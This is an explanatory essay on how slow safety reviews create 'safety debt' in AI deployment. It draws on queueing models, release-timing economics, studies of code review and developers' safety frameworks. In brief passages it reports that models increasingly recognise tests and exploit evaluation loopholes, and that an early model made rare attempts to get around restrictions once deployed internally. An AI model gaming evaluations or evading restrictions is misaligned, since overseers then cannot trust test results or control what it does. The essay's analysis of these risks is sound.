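# How slow safety procedures lead to safety debt in AI deployment

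## What safety debt is, and why time matters to it

Safety debt is the safety work that a deployed AI system needs but has not had. The name comes from "technical debt" in software engineering, which means the future work created by a shortcut that gets software out sooner. A developer can build up safety debt through ignorance, bad luck or trying to save money. It can also build it up for lack of time, because careful testing, review and release take days, weeks or months, and the developer might not delay the launch to allow for them.

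Suppose an insurer's developers have built an AI agent (a language model that can act in other software, such as by looking up a file) to answer customers' questions about their claims. The agent does well in demonstrations. The launch is on Friday, but the safety reviewers need two weeks. The team can postpone, launch a cut-down version, or launch in full and promise to finish the review afterwards. A full launch may never cause harm, but from Friday customers would be using a system whose weaknesses nobody has looked for. The reviewers would also lose their leverage, because the launch would no longer depend on them.

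They would spend the two weeks on several kinds of work. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The insurer might ask the agent a few hundred old questions and check its answers against the files. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail or cause harm, so that the developers can fix weaknesses before someone else finds them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a 2023 US executive order that calls it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In an access review, the company decides which data, systems and permissions a person or an AI agent may use. The insurer would decide, for example, whether its agent may open the medical letters in a claim file. In a staged rollout, the company releases the system to a small group first and widens the group only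 if nothing goes wrong.

Two days of red-teaming can produce the same clean report as two weeks, but the shorter test is weaker evidence that the risk is low. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a red team which finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, because teams with little access or few resources often miss bugs.

### From technical debt to safety debt

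The debt metaphor goes back to Ward Cunningham, a programmer who worked on software for managing portfolios of short-term securities. Cunningham (1992) wrote in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* that "shipping first time code is like going into debt." He thought a little debt speeds development if programmers soon repay it with a rewrite, but is dangerous if they never do, because every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest. In *Technical Debt*, the software engineer Martin Fowler gives the example of a feature that would take four days to add to clean code but takes six in messy code. The two extra days are the interest. Fowler also thinks the comparison with financial loans often misleads people, because shortcuts in code speed teams up only briefly, and the mess starts to slow them down within weeks.

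The term has since spread beyond messy code. *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (Ramač, Mandić and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 653 software practitioners in six countries and asked each for an example of technical debt from a project they had worked on. Test debt, which includes planned tests that nobody ran, made up about 20% of the examples, just behind design debt at 22%. An AI team that puts off its safety tests has technical debt in this ordinary sense.

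*Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* (Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser, 2018) defines safety debt as "unfulfilled safety obligations caused by prioritization decisions" that let a team release working software before it meets its safety requirements. The two researchers' own project, which built software to fly small drones for emergency services, had such debt. Early versions could fly several drones at once, but reliable collision avoidance took much longer to build. The team temporarily banned overlapping flight routes so that field tests could continue. It also created the role of Safety Master, the person who decides whether a release is safe enough, so that safety would not be neglected to meet delivery deadlines.

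In *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, Wallich and Douglas (2026) define safety debt for AI more broadly, as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. They want developers to record those gaps on structured "debt cards". The drone team's debt could include only listed requirements that somebody had decided to put behind other work. Under the newer definition, a company can meet every requirement it has written down and still be in debt, for instance because safeguards that worked on last year's model do not work on a more capable one. Lack of time can therefore explain only part of the debt.

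The term "safety debt" does not yet have a settled meaning. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*. They sorted AI technical debt into 31 types and linked these to six safety hazards and twelve security vulnerabilities. In their scheme, the problem starts with an engineering flaw, which can stay hidden while its effects spread through the data and models that depend on it.

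Whichever definition one prefers, it helps to split safety debt into three parts. The principal is the work needed to close a gap when it opens. For the insurer, that is two weeks of review plus any repairs the review shows are needed. Interest is the growth of that work over time. After six months, other teams may have connected their own tools to the agent and its original developers may have left, so the same review takes two months. Exposure is the risk of harm while the gap stays open. It has no real counterpart in Cunningham's metaphor, and closing the gap late does not undo past exposure. Finishing the review in the autumn clears the principal and the interest, but it does not help a customer whose medical letters leaked in the summer. Exposure can also fall while the principal stays the same. The drone team's rule about routes made a collision much less likely but did not reduce the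 work still needed on collision avoidance.

### Why it is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt

One of the four reasons Wallich and Douglas give is that capabilities and contexts shift unpredictably. The insurer's agent may get a new underlying model in spring and permission to approve small payments in summer, and each change can open gaps that did not exist at launch. Messy code, by comparison, stays about as messy until somebody edits it.

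Closing a gap may also require solving an open scientific problem. Cunningham could plan a rewrite because programmers know how to rewrite code, but nobody can plan a repair that hasn't been invented yet. Bengio and colleagues describe a problem of this sort. It has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Running the same test for another two weeks would not help much to detect it.

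Harms from AI safety gaps also fall largely on third parties, whereas the programmers who shipped rough code at Cunningham's company later had to work with it themselves. If the insurer's agent leaks a file, the customer suffers first, and the insurer suffers only to the extent that courts or regulators penalize it or customers leave.

Finally, adversaries and AI systems themselves may exploit the gaps. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of advanced AI, cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025.

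Ordinary software has some of these problems too. Criminals exploit unpatched programs, and a breach at a bank hurts its customers. AI differs most in that removing some of its safety debt depends on unsolved science. Haste therefore can't explain all of the debt, since a product team with an extra month still could not remove this part.

### The tax on time

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people intend, and an alignment tax is whatever extra a developer gives up to do that work. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* in the early days of ChatGPT. It separates the taxes by what the developer gives up, and one of the three is time.

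A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. Leike proposes measuring it in computing power. For example, if the aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned one, the tax is 100%. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate its answers. He guessed that this tax was roughly 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model, one that has just finished its main training on text, and having a sufficiently aligned one.

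OpenAI's staff spent that time collecting prompts, then human demonstrations of good answers, and training the model on them. Next they collected people's comparisons between answers, trained a second model to predict those preferences, used it to train the first one further, and had people evaluate the result. Most steps needed some repetition and debugging. For GPT-3 the whole pipeline took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, his team could produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing much of the data and code.

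The drop from nine months to three is encouraging, but Leike cautions that more capable models will at some point need different techniques, and that practice with the old pipeline will not shorten the new one. He also points out that even a company without competitors loses money each day it delays, because customers would have paid for the unaligned model.

A company that cared only about sales would still have spent some of those nine months running much of the same pipeline, because most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size. Leike's tax also leaves out steps that happen after the model is ready, such as the insurer's access review, so a wider term is useful. The safe path is the sequence of checks and approvals that an organisation's own rules or sound practice require before people use a system. Safe-path latency is the extra calendar time this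 path takes compared with the quickest way to ship the same system. If the insurer could launch in three days without the review and in seventeen with it, the latency is fourteen days.

Safe-path latency is a descriptive label with no standard measure. It is hard to measure partly because the company usually did not take the quickest route, so somebody has to estimate how long that route would have taken. Checks can also overlap with other work, so a review that runs while developers are still fixing bugs may add no time. For AI companies, the nearest public figure is often the testing window, the time between testers' first access to a model and its release. This is the time testers had, which may be less than they needed.

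### The causal claim, link by link

The hypothesis that slow safety work leads to safety debt is a chain of five links. The safe path is slow, the release date holds although the work is unfinished, the team skips or shortens a safety step, the system stays in use, and the gap grows. All five links must hold for the debt to build up this way. If each held four times out of five, given the ones before it, the full chain would occur in about one release in three.

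Showing that the safe path is slow requires knowing when each check began and ended, how much of that time was work and how much was waiting, and how long the quick route would have taken. Leike's figure of nine months comes from one researcher and covers one pipeline.

Evidence from ordinary software is mixed on whether deadlines lead people to take shortcuts. The practitioners whom Ramač and colleagues surveyed named deadlines more often than any other single cause of technical debt, but they were explaining their own projects' shortcuts, and a deadline is a comfortable explanation. *Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) examined the code itself. It took daily snapshots of eight open-source projects across 371 releases and used an automatic tool to estimate how many minutes it would take to fix the flaws in each snapshot. Debt clearly increased as deadlines approached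 in half of the projects and showed no significant change in the rest, and the study found no evidence that the deadlines were the cause. The paper also cites experiments that point the other way, including one with 54 participants who wrote test cases and reviewed requirements more efficiently, and no less effectively, under time pressure. None of these studies measured safety work. For AI, the useful evidence would be a record of what happened to the release date when a safety check ran late.

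To establish the next link, we need to compare the testing a team planned with the testing it did, and to know why they differ. *The Watchtower Imperative* claims that developers scope their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, and that competitive pressure compresses the time for adversarial testing. That may well be right, but a team may also drop a test because it lacks the skills to run it or thinks it pointless, and in those cases a faster review would not help. The best evidence would come from an organisation that sped up its safe path and measured whether its teams skipped fewer steps afterwards.

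Whether the system stays in use also needs checking, because a demonstration that the company switches off after a week leaves almost no debt. Some teams do go back and finish the review, so for each skipped step, one would want to know whether anybody completed it later and how many people relied on the system in the meantime.

The growth of the gap is probably the hardest link to document. It requires at least two estimates, made months apart, of what it would take to close the same gap, and some record of what the system did in between. Many organisations have no such record. According to survey figures in *The Watchtower Imperative*, fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, monitor their AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse.

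Safety debt may also slow the safety procedures that cause it. Practitioners surveyed by Ramač and colleagues put late delivery among the top three effects of technical debt. If safety debt works the same way, the insurer's reviewers will still be busy with last Friday's agent when the next product arrives, and that product will wait longer for its review.

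## Where the time goes before a release

The speed of the safe path depends largely on which steps have to wait for others. The table combines what OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published about their releases in 2026. In it, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training, and a system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

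| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What it waits for | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Several checkpoints, some without safeguards | Scores on dangerous skills | A usable checkpoint | Computing power, and people for expert trials |
| Safeguard tests | The model with its filters on and off | Rates of refusal and misuse | Nearly final safeguards | Computing power |
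| Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | Access to the model and tools | A list of weaknesses | Access | People |
| Fixes and retests | The list of weaknesses | A changed model or filter, with new scores | The findings, then the fix | People |
| System card | Results of the tests | A public document | The last retest | People |
| Release decision | Results, including outside testers' | A full, limited or postponed launch | The main findings | People |
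| Staged rollout | An approved model | Reports from real use | The decision | How long problems take to appear |

The first three steps can run at the same time and begin before training ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company tests several checkpoints during training and judges risk from both the release candidate's results and the trend leading up to them. Automated tests suit this schedule because rerunning them on a new checkpoint takes mostly computing power. Tests with people are much harder to repeat. In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a language-model specialist for 16 hours on a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent experts then graded their plans.

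Anthropic therefore runs much of its slow human testing on an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners in April 2026, attributes this to the tests' "longer time requirement". Automated scores gave the staff confidence that the earlier version's dangerous abilities were comparable to the final model's. Testing the earlier version keeps the slowest tests out of the last stretch before release, but the results may not hold for the final model if the two versions differ in a way that the automated tests do not measure. Readers can easily miss the substitution. In the September card's summary, Anthropic writes that all the risk evaluations used the final checkpoint of Mythos 5.1, yet in the chapter on biological and chemical tests it says that red-teamers generally used an earlier one.

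Anthropic may shorten testing for a model that does not advance the frontier of AI capabilities by leaving out uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Fable 5, a more capable model that the company had already assessed.

### A 24-hour check and what it missed

Developers often use a new model for their own work before releasing it to the public, a stage called internal deployment. Anthropic used to allow this as soon as a checkpoint looked ready on tests run during training. For Mythos Preview, it first kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel. In one, they replayed a week of real prompts from the company's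 own coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar method, which simulates internal coding traffic to forecast misbehaviour. Anthropic's team then wrote a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. Because the assessments overlapped, one more would have added little calendar time, whereas running a dozen day-long assessments in sequence would have taken nearly two weeks.

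The check found no reason to hold the model back, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model, and the most worrying behaviours appeared only then. The company gives several reasons the check missed these behaviours: its automated auditor does poorly at imitating very long sessions, a small group of testers cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and the short window encouraged a focus on blatant failures. Anthropic still thinks the check was worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

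A short test can miss a behaviour simply because it is rare. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. Testers need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000, and the test settings must provoke the behaviour as often as real work does. Using more computers produces those outputs sooner but doesn't shorten a single long session, so if an agent goes wrong only on the third day of a task, the test takes about three days.

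### Fixes, paperwork and the launch

Retesting is hard to do in parallel with other work because it can't start until there is a fix to test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives dates for one cycle of testing, fixing and retesting. SecureBio, which tests AI models as an external evaluator, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings on 30 October. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every one. SecureBio received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

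The whole loop took 22 days, half of which passed before the updated candidates arrived. Versions with full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so the fix repaired a second layer of defence. If testing had ended with the preliminary findings, OpenAI would have known about the weakness, but SecureBio could not have confirmed the repair.

Staff can draft a system card while the tests run, but they can't finish it until the last results are in. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on launch day. Anthropic corrected its Mythos Preview card a day after publication to remove a quotation that came from a different model. It corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication. The corrections are at most weak evidence of hurry, because the Mythos Preview card runs to more than 240 pages and a few errors are normal in a document of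 that length.

At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings on catastrophic risks, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the model changes the company's published risk assessment. External evaluators also contribute to the launch decision. Much of this can happen quickly if everyone is available, but each person has to wait for the previous person's work.

The release decision can add another stage if the developer decides that the model needs stronger safeguards first. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic offered it only to partners who would use it for defence. Anthropic hoped to release similar abilities to everybody once it had strong enough safeguards. Nine weeks later it released Fable 5, a general-access model of the same class, with new safeguards. Some of that delay went into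 building them, so a faster review could not have removed all of it. A developer can also base access on how much it trusts users, instead of giving it to different groups at different times. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms, Fable for all users and Mythos, with looser safeguards, for organisations that apply and pass vetting.

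### Working time and waiting time

Working time is the time people or computers spend on a check. Waiting time is the rest, such as when a request sits in a reviewer's inbox or a tester waits for a fix. SecureBio's 22 days probably include both, but the dates alone do not show how much of each.

Waiting time grows faster than workload because requests arrive unevenly. A reviewer who is idle on Monday can't use those hours on Thursday, when three requests arrive together. The team can clear the backlog only when it has spare capacity, and it has less of that as it gets busier.

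The simplest queue formula shows how steep the effect is:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here W is the long-run average time from request to finished review, μ (mu) is the number of reviews the team can do in a month, and λ (lambda) is the number of requests it gets in a month. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that a single reviewer (or a team acting as one) handles them one at a time, and that the length of a review varies randomly around its average. It works only while λ is smaller than μ.

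Suppose the review team at the insurer from the earlier example can do 10 reviews in a 30-day month. Each review then takes three days of work on average.

| Reviews possible per month | Requests per month | Average total time | Working | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.5 months (15 days) | 3 days | 12 days |
| 10 | 9.5 | 2 months (60 days) | 3 days | 57 days |
| 12 | 9.5 | 0.4 months (12 days) | 2.5 days | 9.5 days |

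When requests rise from 8 to 9.5 a month, the workload grows by 19% and the total time per request quadruples, though each review still takes three days. A product manager who waits two months for three days of work may well conclude that the reviewers are slow, when they are busy 95% of the time. Raising capacity from 10 to 12 reviews a month cuts the total time by 80%.

The difference comes from how long each team takes to clear a burst of requests. If five extra requests arrive at once, a team with room for two more reviews a month clears them in about two and a half months, while a team with room for one more every two months needs ten months. Another burst is likely during those ten months.

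Real queues differ from the formula. If every review took exactly three days, the waiting time would halve. A team that started with an empty queue and received 9.5 requests a month would take years to get close to the two-month average wait, and by then some applicants would have withdrawn or found a way around the reviewers.

The formula fits the insurer's review desk better than it fits the launch of a major model, because managers can plan for a launch and move it to the front of the queue. External evaluators who serve several developers have less control, and launches tend to bunch. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September. In November the two companies launched their next models eight days apart. An evaluator that tested for both would have had two urgent requests at once, and such bunching makes waits longer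 than the formula predicts.

### When AI writes the code

AI coding tools have produced something close to a natural test of the queue model. In code review, a colleague reads a proposed change to a program, called a pull request, before the team merges it into the product. This review is part of the safe path for the software around a model, and the tools now write changes much faster than people can read them. In the survey for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), many developers predicted that AI-written code would give them far more to review.

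In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

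A team that was already busy more than half the time could not absorb such an increase at its old pace. If requests rise from 6 a month to 12 and capacity stays at 10, the queue keeps growing. At this company, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also commented less often when they did review, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

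Reviews also took longer. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. This is a correlation, and the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the adjustment missed. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which the researchers take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though counting reversals misses many defects. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the pressure on reviewers may be milder elsewhere.

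Reviewers at a much larger company describe similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 more at a multinational software firm. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 56% of those who answered found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. More pressure to review faster was reported by 42% and less by 13%, and 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. These comparisons rely on memory, and only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers. Developers who were struggling may have been more likely to reply.

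AI can speed up reviewing too, but reviewing does not seem to have kept pace so far. In the same survey, 68% thought AI had made their reviewing faster and 11% thought it had made it slower. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suggest that reviewers turn to the tools because they have a heavy load, which seems more plausible than the tools causing the load.

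*Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites stronger evidence of a gain. In a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers, an AI assistant cut the average duration of a review by 23%. Even if reviewers were working for that whole duration, each one's capacity would rise by only about 30%. With 50% more reviewers as well, the firm that He and colleagues studied would have had about double its old capacity for triple the volume.

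At these two companies, the bottleneck has moved at least partly from writing code to reviewing it. Neither study measured safety reviews of AI models, where the requests are fewer and the work is different. But each safety reviewer would also face more requests if AI helps product teams build agents faster and the number of reviewers stays fixed. Some open-source projects have responded by limiting the submissions they review. *The Final Bottleneck*, a developer's essay from February 2026, gives the example of Pi, whose maintainers automatically close pull requests from people they do not already trust.

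## How a deadline changes the decision to release

Each day the insurer's agent waits for review, the company loses the business and savings the agent would have brought in. Testing also finds fewer faults as fewer remain, so at some point another day of testing costs more than it is worth. In 1980, the software reliability researchers Okumoto and Goel calculated where that point lies for ordinary programs. Their model is simple enough to work through by hand, and it shows which costs push a developer to release early.

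### When another day of testing stops paying

Suppose the agent starts with *a* faults, each of which the developers could fix if they knew about it. One might be a wording that gets the agent to show a customer somebody else's file. Every remaining fault has the same chance of turning up on any given day, so testers find many at first and fewer later. By day *t* the average number found is

a(1 − e^(−bt))

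where *b* is the daily rate at which testing turns up the remaining faults. If *a* is 40 and *b* is 0.1, testers find about four faults on the first day. Three weeks later they find about one every two days.

Let *c* be the cost of each day's delay, including the testers' pay. Let *k* be the extra cost the company bears when a fault turns up after release instead of before. A day of testing finds about *b* times the number of faults left and saves *k* on each. The company should stop when this daily saving has fallen to *c*, which gives

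faults left at release = c/(b·k)

With *k* at $200,000 and *c* at $100,000, testing saves about $800,000 a day at first. The saving falls to $100,000 a day after about 21 days, when five faults are left. The table shows the effect of changing the costs or the speed of testing. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Cost of delay per day | Developer's cost per late fault | Days of testing | Faults left |
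|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer bears the full cost | $100,000 | $200,000 | 21 | 5 |
| Developer bears a quarter of it | $100,000 | $50,000 | 7 | 20 |
| Delay is very expensive | $1 million | $200,000 | 0 | 40 |
| Full cost, tests twice as fast | $100,000 | $200,000 | 14 | 2.5 |
| A quarter of the cost, tests twice as fast | $100,000 | $50,000 | 7 | 10 |
| Very expensive delay, tests twice as fast | $1 million | $200,000 | 2 | 25 |

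An insurer that pays for only a quarter of the harm releases two weeks earlier with four times as many faults. It saves about $640,000 compared with testing for 21 days, while the 15 extra faults cost its customers $2.25 million. This can happen even when everyone at the company is careful, as long as the managers count only the costs the company pays.

In this example, faster testing always leaves fewer faults, but it doesn't always lead to an earlier launch. The insurer that pays a quarter of the cost still tests for seven days but finds more faults in that time. When delay costs $1 million a day, faster tests lead the company to test for two days instead of not at all, because a day of testing is now worth more than a day of sales.

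The number of faults at the start does not affect the number left at release. An agent with 80 faults would need about 28 days of testing instead of 21, and the company would still release it with five.

### Queues and fixed dates

If each day of delay costs the company the same amount, a queue for testing does not by itself shorten the testing. Once the company has waited two weeks for its reviewers, it cannot get that time back. It still gains from 21 days of tests, so it releases the agent two weeks later than it would have without the queue, with the same five faults.

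If a company can avoid the queue by skipping the tests, its choice depends on how much of the cost of faults it bears. Releasing the agent untested would cost $8 million in late faults. Testing it for 21 days would cost about $3.1 million, including the delay and the five remaining faults. A company that bears all these costs would therefore wait in a queue for up to 49 days rather than skip the tests. For a company that bears a quarter of the cost of faults, an untested release costs $2 million and a tested one about $1.7 million, so it would skip the tests if the queue were longer than about three days. With a two-week queue, this second company would release the agent with all 40 faults, while the first would still wait to test it.

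That is the model's clearest support for the idea that slow safety work causes safety debt. It also suggests that the effect depends heavily on who pays for the harm.

A fixed launch date can do damage even when the developer bears the full cost, because the cost of delay jumps once the date passes. Suppose the insurer has promised a partner that the agent will be ready on day 21, but the reviewers can't start until day 14. After their seven days of testing, 20 faults remain. Another two weeks of testing would cost $1.4 million in ordinary delay and save $3 million in late faults, so the insurer should break its promise unless that would cost more than another $1.6 million. But the manager who made the promise may lose more by breaking it than the company does.

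A distant launch date can instead justify more testing. If the company could not launch before day 60 anyway, testing until then costs only the testers' pay, so the team may as well continue long after day 21.

### Disasters, hidden faults and rivals

The model uses an average cost per fault, which is a poor guide when one fault could cause a disaster. Suppose one of the 40 faults would cost $1 billion and testers are as likely to find it as any other. After 21 days, there is still about a one-in-eight chance that it remains. The company should now test for about 69 days in total. But a company worth $50 million can't lose more than it has, so it would stop after about 41 days if it counted only its own losses. The most dangerous faults may also be harder to find than the rest, in which case both figures are too low.

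Because some harm is irreversible, developers who expect to learn more about the danger soon have a reason to wait longer than average outcomes alone suggest. A company can launch a delayed product later, but it can't take back a leaked medical letter or a model that people have already downloaded.

The team must also guess how many faults there are. If it assumes 40 but there are 80, it will stop after 21 days with ten faults left instead of the five it expected. Other faults may never turn up however long the tests run, for instance if the model detects that it is being tested.

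The cost of delay also depends on what rivals do. Suppose half of the insurer's $100,000 daily cost of delay is business that would go to a competitor that launched first. If both companies waited together, neither would lose that business. Each would then do best to test for 28 days and release with 2.5 faults instead of five. The basic argument for a common minimum wait is that neither company can get this result alone.

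### Selling first and fixing later

A company can also reduce the cost of faults found after release by preparing to repair them quickly. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software firm that can release a buggy product early and invest in patching it. Writing a patch costs the same however many customers install it, and copying it costs almost nothing. A larger market therefore gives the firm more reason to release early with more bugs and fix them afterwards.

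Early release is not necessarily bad for customers in this model. A monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, probably because it ignores the share of the benefit from earlier use that customers would keep. An earlier version of the paper (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) adds a second firm. The firm whose product is worth more to customers then enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but its customers can use it sooner and receive better patches.

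This reasoning applies well to some AI faults. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter for every user on the same day, and OpenAI got updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra to SecureBio within a week of hearing about the weakness described earlier. *Patching the Cloud* points out that a vendor that runs its own software also bears a larger share of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it. In Okumoto and Goel's model, a larger share means longer testing, but easy patching favors earlier release, so hosting could move the release date in either direction.

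Patching works badly if the harm is done before anyone notices the fault, if users run their own copies of the model, or if nobody knows how to make the repair. It also requires the vendor to keep its promise to fix things once the product is selling. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) studied software flaws shared by several vendors and found that how long a vendor took to patch one depended partly on whether its direct rivals had the same flaw, and partly on whether vendors in other markets did. The competitive pressure that brings a launch forward may therefore also affect how long flaws stay unpatched afterwards.

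### How people work under time pressure

In these models, testers work equally well whatever the date. Real testers might cut corners or concentrate harder as a launch approaches.

The surveys suggest that teams cut corners to meet deadlines. In the study by Ramač and colleagues, which was part of an international family of technical debt surveys called InsighTD, practitioners most often blamed deadlines for the debt. But the surveys asked people about debt they had seen, so the results can't show how many projects met equally tight deadlines without taking on any.

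In 2001, the management researcher Robert Austin modeled why developers who care about quality still take shortcuts. They fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers, so when a task turns out to be harder than expected, they take a shortcut that their manager can't see. Adding slack to every deadline does not always solve this, because a developer who misses a generous date looks even worse. Very tight deadlines can stop the shortcuts, because when nearly everybody misses the date, missing it does little harm to anyone's career. This only helps if the company is willing to let the dates slip, and a publicly announced launch usually makes that harder.

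Moderate pressure may do no harm. Ning Nan and Donald Harter tested this idea in 2009 with project data from a large international technology firm. They expected a U-shaped pattern, in which some pressure makes projects faster and cheaper but too much makes them slower and more expensive. They found this pattern for budget pressure but no significant curve for schedule pressure.

Time pressure did no harm either in the experiment that Edbert and colleagues cite, but its participants had set tasks. They did not have to decide which tests to run, which is the most important choice in safety work. A product team that is short of time can skip a test or replace a slow one with a quick one. People may do each test just as well under pressure and still do fewer of the tests that matter.

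Anthropic has described something like this in its own safety work. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, records that the company originally had to assess its models comprehensively every three months. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months of accumulated improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective computing power. It wrote that the shorter cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. In July 2026 it also allowed its regular risk reports to describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, partly so that staff would not have to add recent changes at short notice.

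A company has an interest in looser rules, so its own account of why it loosened them deserves some caution. Still, the explanation is plausible and is what we would expect if pressure changes which tests people do. The pressure here came from a safety rule rather than a product launch, because requiring frequent tests can leave less time for good ones.

### Rivals in OpenAI's rules

Besides taking customers, a rival can reduce the extra harm that a company's release would cause. If the rival's unprotected model already helps people carry out cyberattacks, a weakness in the company's own safeguards adds less harm. In Okumoto and Goel's terms, the rival raises *c* and lowers *k*, and both changes favour an earlier release.

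OpenAI has written the second kind of reasoning into its rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards it requires before deploying models that could cause severe harm. A clause headed "Marginal risk" allows OpenAI to change the level of safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

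OpenAI summed up the clause as "we may adjust our requirements" when it announced the framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism, and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

The conditions limit how far standards could fall. Two companies that both followed them could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other. A third company with no such rule could still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own. OpenAI would at least have to announce any change, so others should be able to see when it uses the clause.

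OpenAI considers rivals' models even when nobody invokes the clause about rivals in its framework. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models when it recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The framework sets conditions for using the clause but attaches no similar conditions to this step.

The pace of releases has shaped the framework too. OpenAI says it can now deploy better models more often than ever, so it needs evaluations that can keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. OpenAI uses slower methods, such as red-teaming by human experts or laboratory studies, to check the automated tests periodically or as an extra step if the advisory group asks for it. The group is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and OpenAI's leadership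 can reject them.

This may be a sensible use of scarce experts, because a slow study of every small update would take their time away from the updates that matter. But the company is also fitting its tests to its release schedule, and the approach will work only if the automated tests reliably show when the slower ones are necessary.

The April 2025 text seems to be the latest published version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 companion document on how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps that text in force. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 text on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model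 to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

### Anthropic's revision

Anthropic has changed its rules more fundamentally. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that under the first version of this commitment, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

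The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard on its own.

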